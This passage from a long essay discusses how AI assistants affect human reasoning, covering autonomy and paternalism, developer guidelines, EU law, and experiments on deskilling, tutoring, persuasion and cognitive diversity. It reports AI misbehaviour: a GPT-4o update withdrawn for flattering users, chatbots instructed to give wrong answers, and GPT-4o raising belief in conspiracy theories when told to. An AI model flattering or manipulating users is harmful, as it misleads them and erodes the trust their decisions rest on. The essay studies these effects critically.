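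### Flourishing that people choose for themselves

Laukkonen and colleagues give AI a larger role in improving people's lives than Koralus does, but they too see the danger of paternalism. They want AI systems that are safe and also actively support human flourishing, in ways that vary with context and that users help to define. They warn that such a system can overstep if it contains hidden assumptions about how people should live and pushes users towards a few values in the name of kindness.

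Their solution is *self-determined flourishing*, in which people and communities decide what a system should help them become. One person may want an assistant that just follows instructions, while another may want one that supports her long-term development, even when that means resisting what she asks for today. The woman could tell her assistant in January to point out errors in her reasoning, and if it corrected her in June, it would be doing what she had asked.

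This works well for people who know they want to improve, but less well for those who are confident they don't need to, and Ahlstrom-Vij thinks there are many of them. If he is right, the woman may turn down the setting that would have helped her. Laukkonen and colleagues could reply that this is her decision, and that a system able to overrule it for her own good would be the technocratic imposition they reject. An assistant can reduce the problem by offering something specific, since many people who wouldn't agree to have their biases corrected would accept an offer to see why a 90 percent test can leave them with a 9 percent risk.

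Giving communities a say is also a problem when a community and its members disagree. For example, a religious school and one of its pupils may want different things from the pupil's AI assistant. If the school decides, the pupil's flourishing isn't self-determined, even if the arrangement respects differences between communities.

### Keeping people as they are can be paternalistic

Strict preservationists also face the charge of paternalism, which people usually make against those who want to change others. If an assistant refused to teach the woman the counting method because its designers believed she was better off with her natural way of thinking, it would be interfering with her inquiry for her own good without consulting her. A doctor who hid an effective treatment because he thought patients should live naturally would be doing something similar.

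The charge is weaker if she hasn't asked. An assistant that answers her question without mentioning the method leaves her free to find it elsewhere, and nobody can offer everyone everything they might benefit from. But if designers deliberately kept the method from all users to preserve ordinary habits, they would be making a decision for millions of people who could easily have made it themselves.

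A preservationist might say the policy is meant to protect a shared human practice, not to benefit the woman. Then it isn't paternalistic, but it exposes her to the risk of a needless operation for the sake of the practice, and she could fairly object to that as well.

Withholding help is different when the person has chosen it. A student may ask a tutor not to give her the answers because she wants to find them herself. If she changes her mind the night before an exam, the tutor could remind her why she asked, but continuing to refuse would be harder to justify.

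### What developers say they want

Two large AI developers have published detailed accounts of how they want their models to behave. Both treat autonomy as important, but they differ on how far a model should try to improve its users.

Anthropic wants Claude to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Anthropic also suggests a test for manipulation. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing her, or expects her to be upset if she found out, something has probably gone wrong. The steering default could easily fail this test, while the counts and the offered lesson would pass.

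Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude needn't teach them unless they have said they want to improve their skills. Anthropic also thinks people can depend on an AI system as they depend on an encyclopedia or a good doctor, as long as their trust responds to how reliable it is. This fits the woman's case quite well. Claude should give her the figure, and her reaction should affect whether it goes on to a lesson.

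Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions and to be reticent about its own opinions on them. Its reason is that an assistant that talks with a great many people could make their views more alike, even if each conversation seemed harmless. Companies that build on Claude can turn off the balance for some purposes, such as writing one-sided speeches for a debating app.

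OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) lists giving users the information they need for informed decisions among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier edition, describes a principle called "Seek the truth together", under which a model should help users make their own best decisions without steering them towards an agenda. The October edition also added a section against fostering isolation or emotional reliance. Emotional reliance differs from losing the ability to work out a risk, though a person could have both problems.

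According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. Models should instead follow instructions within set limits. For example, if a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first making the user justify the business. OpenAI makes objectivity a default that only an explicit instruction can change, and says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time spent that doesn't benefit them. This leaves less room for a duty to improve people than does Anthropic's hope that AI will make them "smarter and saner".

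Children are a harder case because they have had less chance to form their own views and adults often make decisions for them. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from adults'.

### What European law forbids

These documents are commitments that the companies wrote for themselves. The European Union's AI Act goes further and bans some kinds of influence. Since February 2025 it has been illegal in the EU to sell or use an AI system when all of the following are true:

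- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

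The first ban would probably cover an assistant that used false claims to frighten the woman into an unnecessary operation, but probably not one that quietly steered her towards a harmless follow-up test, because the ban requires significant harm. It therefore doesn't cover most benevolent paternalism. It is also hard to apply to slow changes in how someone reasons, since a regulator would have to connect the change to a particular decision and then to significant harm.

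### Aims and behaviour

These texts describe how assistants are meant to behave and aren't evidence of how they do behave. Anthropic says in its preface that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the ideals described there. OpenAI says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. It explains that training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the wrong thing, that training can't cover every situation, and that a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead it to behave wrongly in other situations.

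In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering, even though OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against flattering users.

OpenAI has since released test scenarios to check whether its models follow the Model Spec. It reports broad improvement over time and attributes a small part of it to judging older models by newer rules. OpenAI wrote the rules and scenarios and interpreted the results, so outside testing would be more convincing.

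Even an independent version of these tests would examine only what a model says. It could show that an assistant gave the woman balanced information and offered her a lesson without pressuring her to take it. To find out whether her reasoning improved, researchers would have to give her another leaflet months later and see how she assesses it without the assistant. Some tutoring trials now similarly test students after taking the AI away.

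## What experiments show about AI's effects on human reasoning

Whether AI seems to improve or damage people's reasoning depends a good deal on what researchers measure and when. For the woman with the positive test, they could measure four outcomes:

- *Performance with the tool*: whether she judges her result correctly while she has the assistant.
- *Performance without the tool*: whether she judges another leaflet correctly soon afterwards, on her own.
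- *Lasting skill*: whether she can still do this months later.
- *General capacity*: whether her memory, attention and ability to learn new methods have changed, including for problems that have nothing to do with medical tests.

The 9 percent figure alone would improve only her performance with the tool. A lesson in counting could leave her with a lasting skill even if it went badly at the time. Most experiments have tested people while they had access to the AI or soon after they lost it. There is much less evidence about lasting skill, and very little about general capacity.

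### Following a chatbot's mistakes

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments with 1,372 people that tested what happens when a chatbot is wrong. They used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20.

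People given a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could consult it on any puzzle. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, and to explain each answer briefly. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
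| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8 percent of the time, compared with 73.2 percent across all three experiments. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny.

Both percentages make the chatbot look more harmful than it was. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Many of those who followed its bad advice would therefore have made a mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm, but it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot had no effect on those puzzles, it lowered accuracy by about 27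 percentage points on the rest, which is still a large effect.

The experiments also can't show that people stopped thinking, because Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from the answers. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered. Trusting the chatbot at first may also have been reasonable, since nobody had told participants that it would be wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

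The increase in people's confidence is harder to defend. People with the chatbot reported 77 percent confidence in their answers, compared with 65 percent for people without it. Their accuracy was only about 5 points higher, averaged over the puzzles where the chatbot was right and those where it was wrong. People who had received more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

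In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Under the same limit, people who had consulted the chatbot at least twice answered 71.3 percent correctly when the chatbot was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for everyone else. Shaw and Nave take this as evidence that incentives and feedback reduce surrender. But the same people also did much better on the one puzzle they had to solve alone. They got it right 64.2 percent of the time, compared with 45.5 percent when the chatbot was wrong, a gap of about 19 points.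 For people without rewards or feedback, the gap was about 12 points. So incentives and feedback made people more careful in general, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by at least as much as it did for the others.

Each person saw only seven puzzles in one sitting, and Shaw and Nave point out that these puzzles capture just one form of thinking. Most questions people ask an assistant don't have a tempting wrong answer, though the woman's question does. If an assistant confirmed that she was 90 percent likely to be ill, she would have little reason to doubt it.

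### Taking the chatbot away

People can rely heavily on a chatbot and still learn from it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial that tested whether students do. It involved nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops, on problems closely resembling the ones they had practised.

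Some classes practised with their books and notes. Others had one of two chatbots that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4: GPT Base, a plain chatbot, or GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints and not the answer. The school had assigned students to these classes at random, so the groups should have been similar at the start. The scores below are out of 100 and are adjusted for students' earlier grades and a few other differences.

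| Practised with | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Students with GPT Base did 48 percent better than the book group in practice but 17 percent worse in the exam, a difference of about 5 points out of 100. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and had almost no effect on exam scores.

GPT Base more likely harmed students by letting them copy answers instead of working them out than by teaching them mistakes. The message students sent most often was "What is the answer?" GPT Base gave the correct answer to the practice problems only 51 percent of the time, so Bastani and colleagues compared problems it usually got right with problems it usually got wrong. When its reasoning was wrong, students did much worse in practice, but the harm to their exam answers was about the same.

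This matters for predicting the effects of newer AI models, which make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. Students would pick up fewer errors from them, but would also have more reason to copy, because the answers would more often be right.

Students misjudged how the chatbots had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam, which they hadn't. The students' approval would therefore have been a misleading guide to whether the chatbots were good for their learning.

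The exam came straight after practice, so the trial measured performance without the tool, not lasting skill. Teachers had also given GPT Tutor, but not GPT Base, the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, so the trial can't separate the effect of GPT Tutor's hints from the effect of this extra information.

Adults learning a skill for work show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior software engineers code with a programming library that was new to them. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67 percent for those who coded by hand. The assistant didn't make them significantly faster. Within the AI group, engineers who asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But the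 engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the better scorers may simply have been keener to learn.

### The essay study

The best-known study of skill loss is also one of the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions. One group used an AI chatbot, another used a search engine, and a third used no tools. According to The Decoder, the chatbot was GPT-4o and most participants were students at Boston-area universities. The researchers recorded participants' brain activity with EEG (sensors on the scalp). They reported that the AI group had the weakest connections between brain regions, had more trouble quoting from their own essays, and felt less strongly that the essays were theirs.

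Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and switched conditions, so those who had used the chatbot now wrote alone. Their brain activity did not fully reach the level of people who had written unaided from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues call this effect "cognitive debt", and many people took the study as evidence that ChatGPT damages the brain.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study with this design needs about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also say it is unclear how the researchers chose up to 1,000 statistical tests of the EEG data and corrected for running so many. With enough tests, some will look significant by chance. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* also reports in one place that people who switched from AI to writing alone quoted their essays better than the other group, and in another place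 that they quoted them worse.

The search-engine group's results are also a problem for the idea of cognitive debt. Stanković and colleagues note that this group could quote from their essays as well as people who had used no tool, even though the group had relied on an outside tool. In the fourth session, people wrote about topics they had already written about, and there was no comparison group that kept the same tool, so familiarity with the topic could explain some of the changes.

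Even if every number is right, most of the results describe what people do while they have the chatbot. People can't be expected to quote sentences they didn't write. Someone who takes a taxi uses her legs less than someone who walks, but this doesn't show that her legs have become weaker. Only the fourth session could show whether using the chatbot weakens people's abilities, and it had the fewest participants.

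### Doctors with decades of practice

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who, unlike students and junior engineers, had already acquired their skills. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

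In late 2021 four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. They used it on some days and not on others. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648).

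A fall of 6 points would be serious for patients, but allowing for chance alone, the data fit a fall of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The later group of patients was slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and included more men, which should raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had not randomly assigned patients to the two groups, so something else that changed that winter could be responsible. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, stayed almost the same.

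The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost their skill or had stopped using it fully. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was helping them. A doctor who had got used to waiting for the AI's marker might recover quickly once she noticed the habit.

In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), including Stefan Buijsman, who co-wrote *Autonomy by Design*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can pay more attention to others, such as making sure that no section of the bowel goes unseen. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. These recommendations are sensible. However, the study did not measure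 whether the doctors had improved at anything else, so reallocation is as much a guess as permanent loss. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had meant their study only to generate hypotheses.

Patients may still be better off with the AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which it raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. But if doctors who are used to AI do worse without it, trials that compare their results with and without it will exaggerate the benefit. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 30 percent of patients with the AI. That would be 7.6 points better than their 22.4 percent on days without it, but only 1.6 points better than their rate before they had ever used it.

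### Tutors that teach

In the Turkish trial, the hint-giving tutor prevented a loss but didn't produce a gain. Other trials have found gains, and the best known comes from a physics course at Harvard. Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 194 students into two groups. One group learned a topic at home from a GPT-4 tutor, while the other learned it in a class where students worked through problems together with instructors' help. The next week the groups swapped and studied a new topic. Tests before and after each lesson showed that the typical student learned more than twice as much from the AI tutor, usually in less time.

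The result is more impressive because classes of this kind usually teach physics better than lectures do. The instructors had also put a lot of work into the tutor, giving it full solutions and instructing it to reveal one step at a time, after asking students to try the step themselves. The tutor also let students go at their own pace, which a class can't do, and the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from that. The trial covered only two topics, at a very selective university, and tested students right after the lesson, so it doesn't show that they would know more physics at the end of a year.

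A plausible reason the Turkish students didn't gain is that the chatbot helped only with practice, where much of the learning comes from the effort itself. Their teachers had already taught the material, whereas at Harvard the tutor introduced it.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an earlier experiment that used AI only to write hints. The 274 participants worked on mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help. People with ChatGPT's hints improved by 17 percent, and people with no help by 1.85 percent. People with ChatGPT's hints also improved more than people with human tutors' hints, but that difference could have been chance. The word "equivalent" in the title is a little too strong, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

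Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, can't yet show whether students keep the skills they learn with AI. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that the effects didn't differ significantly by how long students used the AI, what kind of task they did, or which version of ChatGPT they had. Only a test given some time after students stop using the AI can measure whether they keep what they learned, so the result on length of use doesn't show that the benefits last.

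### Arguing people out of their beliefs

Some of the longest follow-ups are in studies of belief. In an early one, published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, answering each person's reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. It barely changed among people who had talked to the AI about something unrelated. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

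Later work supports the idea that the evidence persuaded people. In a 2025 follow-up, the same three researchers varied the AI's instructions and found that its effect largely disappeared when it was told to argue without facts. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about equally well when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so people weren't simply deferring to a machine.

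Talking with an AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported three experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. When told to argue for the theory, GPT-4o raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. Participants rated the AI more highly when it argued for the theory. It raised belief much less when told to use only accurate information, and a second conversation correcting the first reversed the increase.

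A person can change her mind for reasons that seem good to her, and feel pleased about it, whether or not those reasons are true. To know whether an AI system has influenced her legitimately, she has to check its claims, not just consider how the conversation felt.

These experiments measured what people believed, not how they reasoned. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory after reading better evidence may still weigh evidence the same way as before. In the 2024 study, people also became slightly less inclined to believe conspiracy theories the AI hadn't mentioned. That could mean they became more careful about such claims, or only that they trusted the people who make them a little less.

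### How much depends on design

The two Turkish chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4, so the 5-point loss with GPT Base was avoidable. The difference in results came from the instructions and the information teachers supplied. This is the clearest evidence that design matters, because students in the same school used both versions on the same problems. The conspiracy experiments give similar evidence about belief, since one extra instruction made the AI much worse at spreading falsehoods.

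*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* studied AI mentoring for disadvantaged students. The AI could not do students' work for them and had to focus on their strategies and on getting them to reflect. The paper reaches the same conclusion, that AI with these limits can help students manage their own learning, and calls for longer follow-up.

A tool's design has less effect when people can switch to another tool. A student who wants the answer tonight can close a tutor that gives only hints and open a chatbot that gives solutions. The Turkish school had staff in the room to prevent this, but a developer can't arrange that for people at home. Some effects may also come from having reliable help at all, whatever the tool's design. The colonoscopy system did roughly what its designers intended, and as a remedy van de Sande and colleagues suggest changing how hospitals schedule its use.

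*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) found that careful use of AI did not come automatically to students with academic seniority or previous experience of AI. The study surveyed 299 students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). *Thinking Less, Trusting More* also raises the possibility of a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students hand over their work, become less able to do it, and so hand over more. This cycle remains a hypothesis, because a survey can show only which attitudes and habits go together, and students who already found the work hard may have been the ones who delegated it.

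### Skills and basic capacities

Losing a skill is different from losing a general capacity, though people sometimes describe all these results as evidence that AI makes people less intelligent. If the woman stops working out risks for herself, she may forget the counting method, but her ability to hold numbers in mind or to relearn the method might be unaffected.

There is a reasonable argument that such capacities are hard to damage in this way:

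1. If using a narrow skill kept general capacities strong, then practising narrow skills should improve those capacities.
2. Practising narrow skills mostly improves only those skills.
3. So giving up a narrow skill probably does little harm to general capacities.

Research on "brain training" games gives the second premise good support. Adrian Owen and colleagues reported in 2010 that more than 11,000 people who trained online for six weeks improved at the tasks they practised, but not at other tasks, even closely related ones.

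But the effects of six weeks of games may not predict the effects of years of schooling. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data from more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises intelligence test scores by one to five points. Those scores partly reflect familiarity with tests, as the Flynn effect probably does, but they suggest that a long period of varied mental work can improve more than one skill. A child who lets an assistant do most of her schoolwork may therefore give up more than an adult who lets it handle her risk calculations, which are closer to a brain-training game than to a year of school.

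No trial has yet followed children who grew up with capable AI assistants for long enough to settle this. Such a trial would be difficult to run because it needs a comparison group that goes without AI for years while everyone around them uses it. Researchers may have to compare schools or regions that adopted AI at different times, but as in the colonoscopy study, other changes could also explain any difference they find.

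### Why a test score is not a measure of wellbeing

Even if someone knew exactly how much an assistant had raised or lowered the woman's performance, skill and capacity, they could not tell from that alone how her life was going.

In the colonoscopy study, the loss mainly affects the wellbeing of patients, not doctors. If a doctor misses an adenoma, her patient may get cancer, and the doctor may never find out. Her detection rate is a good measure of how well she protects patients, but a very indirect measure of her own wellbeing.

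Whether the Turkish students were worse off depends on the theory of wellbeing. For a hedonist, it depends on whether they enjoyed the sessions and how the lower marks affected their later happiness. On a desire theory, it matters whether a student wanted to learn mathematics or only to pass. Someone who thinks understanding is good in itself has the most reason to care about the exam, but even then the exam is an imperfect measure, because a student can pass by remembering a procedure she doesn't understand.

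These theories can also favour different tools. Stanković and colleagues point out that in the essay study, people who wrote without help were less satisfied with their essays after the first session than people in the other groups. Because they did more of the work themselves, someone who counts achievement as part of wellbeing might still say the session was better for them. This conflict didn't arise at Harvard, because students who learned more from the AI tutor also reported feeling more engaged.

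Some trials measure things closer to wellbeing, but they tend not to test reasoning. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and measured loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot, but not reasoning. People who used it more were lonelier at the end, although lonely people may also have chosen to use it more.

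Researchers would need to follow the woman long enough to see what she did with the assistant's answers before they could tell whether it was good for her. They could ask whether she had an operation she didn't need, how much she worried while she waited, and whether she would choose the same help again. After a year with the assistant, she might be worse at reading a leaflet but still better off because it had spared her the operation. Or she might have learned to read every leaflet correctly but regret that she no longer talks these decisions over with her sister.

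## Differences in how people think, and whether AI reduces them

An assistant could improve the thinking of everyone who uses it and still harm them as a group, if it led them all to think alike. The woman with the positive test starts from the numbers on her leaflet, while her sister starts from people they know who had the same test. If they both ask the same assistant first, each may reason better but stop noticing what the other has missed. Some people see this danger, across millions of users, as a reason for AI to leave human thinking alone.

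### Opinions, methods and minds

*Cognitive diversity* means differences in how people represent problems, search for answers and weigh evidence. It isn't the same as disagreement. Two doctors who both estimate a patient's risk by counting cases can disagree because they have read different studies. Two sisters can agree that a woman should wait for a second test, although one reached that conclusion by calculation and the other by remembering an aunt who waited.

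In *Making the Difference*, the social scientist Scott Page (2007) separates two parts of a method. A perspective is how a person represents the possibilities, and a heuristic is how she searches through them. A cook with a bland soup reaches for the cumin, notices the curry powder beside it and uses that. If she had arranged her jars by colour, the same way of searching might have led her to cinnamon.

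People's thinking can also differ for reasons other than the methods they choose. *Neurodiversity* is the natural variation in how people's brains work, including autism, dyslexia and ADHD. In 2017 George Farmer, Simon Baron-Cohen and William Skylark found that adding a third, inferior product as a decoy changed autistic adults' choices between two products less than it changed non-autistic adults' choices. Decoys sway most people, so an assistant that treated the typical response as correct would teach these autistic adults to make a mistake.

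Differences in thinking can be valuable because they help a group. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), which studies product ideas written by AI, treats variety only as a means to better top ideas. On that view, a company that could find the best idea without variety would have no reason to want variety. But people may also value differences between minds for their own sake, as many value differences between languages. And an autistic person's claim to be allowed to think in her own way doesn't depend on whether her colleagues find it useful.

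### Mill's experiments of living

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gave reasons of both kinds. His argument from usefulness runs roughly as follows:

1. People make mistakes, and most of what they take for truth is only half true.
2. To find out what a way of life is worth, someone has to try it.
3. So people should be free to try different ways of life, as long as they don't harm others.

Mill called these trials "experiments of living". He thought few of them would improve on established practice, but that everyone else could learn from those that did.

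Mill also thought that individuality was part of a person's wellbeing. He argued that someone who does a thing only because it is the custom makes no choice, and that judgement, like a muscle, grows stronger only with use. He accepted that custom is evidence of what other people have learned. But their experience may have been narrow, they may have misread it, or the custom may not suit the person following it. He thought that even following a good and suitable custom does nothing to develop a person who follows it blindly.

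This is a good argument against everyone taking the same advice from the same assistant, and an equally good one against keeping habits just because they are ordinary, since the uniformity that worried Mill came from custom. He also wanted the young to learn the established results of human experience. The counting method is one of those results, so people don't need to keep misreading test results for others to learn from their mistakes.

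### When errors cancel

Page gives a mathematical reason for wanting variety. Suppose several people estimate a number and a group uses the average of their estimates. Then:

*squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates*

The variance is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Each person's error is her distance from the group's average plus the average's distance from the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over everyone gives the equation, because the distances above and below the group's average add up to zero, which makes the cross terms vanish.

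Suppose the true number is 100 and three people estimate 80, 100 and 130. Then an AI system tells all three that the answer is 110, and they believe it.

| | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 100 and 130 | 433 | 422 | 11 |
| 110, 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The individuals' guesses are now more accurate on average, but the group's combined guess is less accurate because one person's low guess no longer offsets another's high one. The person who was exactly right is also now wrong.

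A better AI system would have helped the group too. If it had told them 102, the group's squared error would have been 4. The people also happened to err in opposite directions, with some guessing too high and others too low. If they had guessed 120, 130 and 140, their average would have had a squared error of 900, and moving everyone to 110 would have reduced each person's error as well as the group's.

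Page applied the equation to seven experts who predicted the order in which teams would pick players in the 2005 American football draft. Their average squared error was 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the group's error was 34.4. The best single expert had an error of 75.

He concludes that diversity matters as much as individual ability, and calls this a mathematical fact. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that ability and diversity can't vary separately, because both depend on the same estimates. If the person who guessed 130 guesses 190 instead, the variance rises from 422 to 2,289, but the group's squared error also rises, from 11 to 544. The blog post *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) gives the correct version, which is that if the members of two groups have the same average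 squared error, the group with more varied estimates has the more accurate average. Romaniega acknowledges that Page gets this right in a later book.

The screening problem shows that variety can be of little use without accuracy. The three common mistakes among the Salzburg students lead to estimates of 0.9, 81 and 90 percent for the woman's risk. These answers vary widely, but their average is 57 percent, far from the right answer of about 9 percent.

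The accuracy of an average also matters only to people who use the average. If the three people who guessed 80, 100 and 130 each had to make a separate decision, the AI system would have helped the two whose guesses were furthest off. It would be odd to withhold its advice out of concern for their wellbeing, since keeping their errors in balance would sacrifice their interests to the group's.

### Does diversity beat ability?

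Members of a group also solve problems by improving on one another's attempts. Hong and Page (2004) proved a theorem about this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, and it became famous under the slogan "diversity trumps ability".

A simplified version of Romaniega's example shows the idea. A problem has four possible solutions, A, B, C and D, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100. Mara can improve A to B and C to D, but gets stuck at B. Joe can improve B to C, but gets stuck at A and C. If each starts from a random solution, Mara averages 75 and Joe about 69, so Mara is the better solver. Two copies of Mara working together still average 75, because both get stuck at B. Mara and Joe together always reach D, because each can improve the solutions where the other gets stuck.

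The theorem makes these assumptions:

- From any starting point, a solver ends at a solution at least as good, and a second try from there changes nothing.
- The problem is difficult, so no solver always finds the best solution.
- The solvers are diverse, so at any solution except the best, at least one of them can move on.
- A single solver is the best on average.
- A group gets stuck only where every member is stuck.

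Hong and Page consider solvers drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. They prove that, with probability one, there are group sizes for which a random group does better than an equally large group of the best solvers from a bigger draw. A large enough random group will contain everyone it needs to reach the best solution. If the bigger draw is large enough, its best members will all be copies of the single best solver, who sometimes gets stuck.

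They also ran a simulation in which each solver looked for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle by trying three step lengths. Teams of the ten best of the 6,840 possible solvers scored 93.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 96.1 for teams of ten random solvers.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is false as stated because it omits a necessary condition, that every solution has a different value. She thinks the corrected theorem is trivial, since it only compares a group containing everybody with copies of one member. She illustrates this with a die whose faces stand for six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty from 10,000 throws will be fifty copies of the best solver. An employer could not choose workers this way, because each applicant can be hired only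 once.

Thompson also reran the simulation with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. These teams did worse than the typical random team, so she attributes the original result to randomness.

Philosophers have defended the theorem. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, but values her point about randomness. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (Singer 2019) argues that diversity is the explanation, not randomness, and calls for clearer ways to measure diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the models, concludes that they give no reliable evidence about when diversity beats ability.

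That last verdict seems right to me. In the one run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so a random team gave up very little ability. Romaniega also proves an opposite theorem, in which the more able group wins. It assumes that members can undo each other's changes and that the diverse group has one member who sometimes makes things worse. That leaves the modest point that Mayo-Wilson takes from Hong and Page's theorem, that choosing the best individuals isn't always the way to build the best team.

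But Thompson's complaint about copies has less force when the solvers are AI systems, because fifty people can consult the same model, while an employer can't hire fifty copies of an applicant. If the model tends to get stuck in the same place each time, people gain little by comparing its answers. This matters for hard problems with many possible approaches, such as designing a new drug, but much less for the woman's risk estimate, which anyone who knows the method can get right alone.

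### Does AI make people more alike?

An early experiment also found that AI improved individual work but made the group's work less varied. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked people to write very short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4. Six hundred other people evaluated 293 of the stories and rated those written with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. However, the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another.

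In the preprint *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested whether it matters how people use AI. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors and explained them. Some had no AI, some received ideas from it, and some thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it. A program then scored how similar each metaphor was to the rest of its group.

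| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
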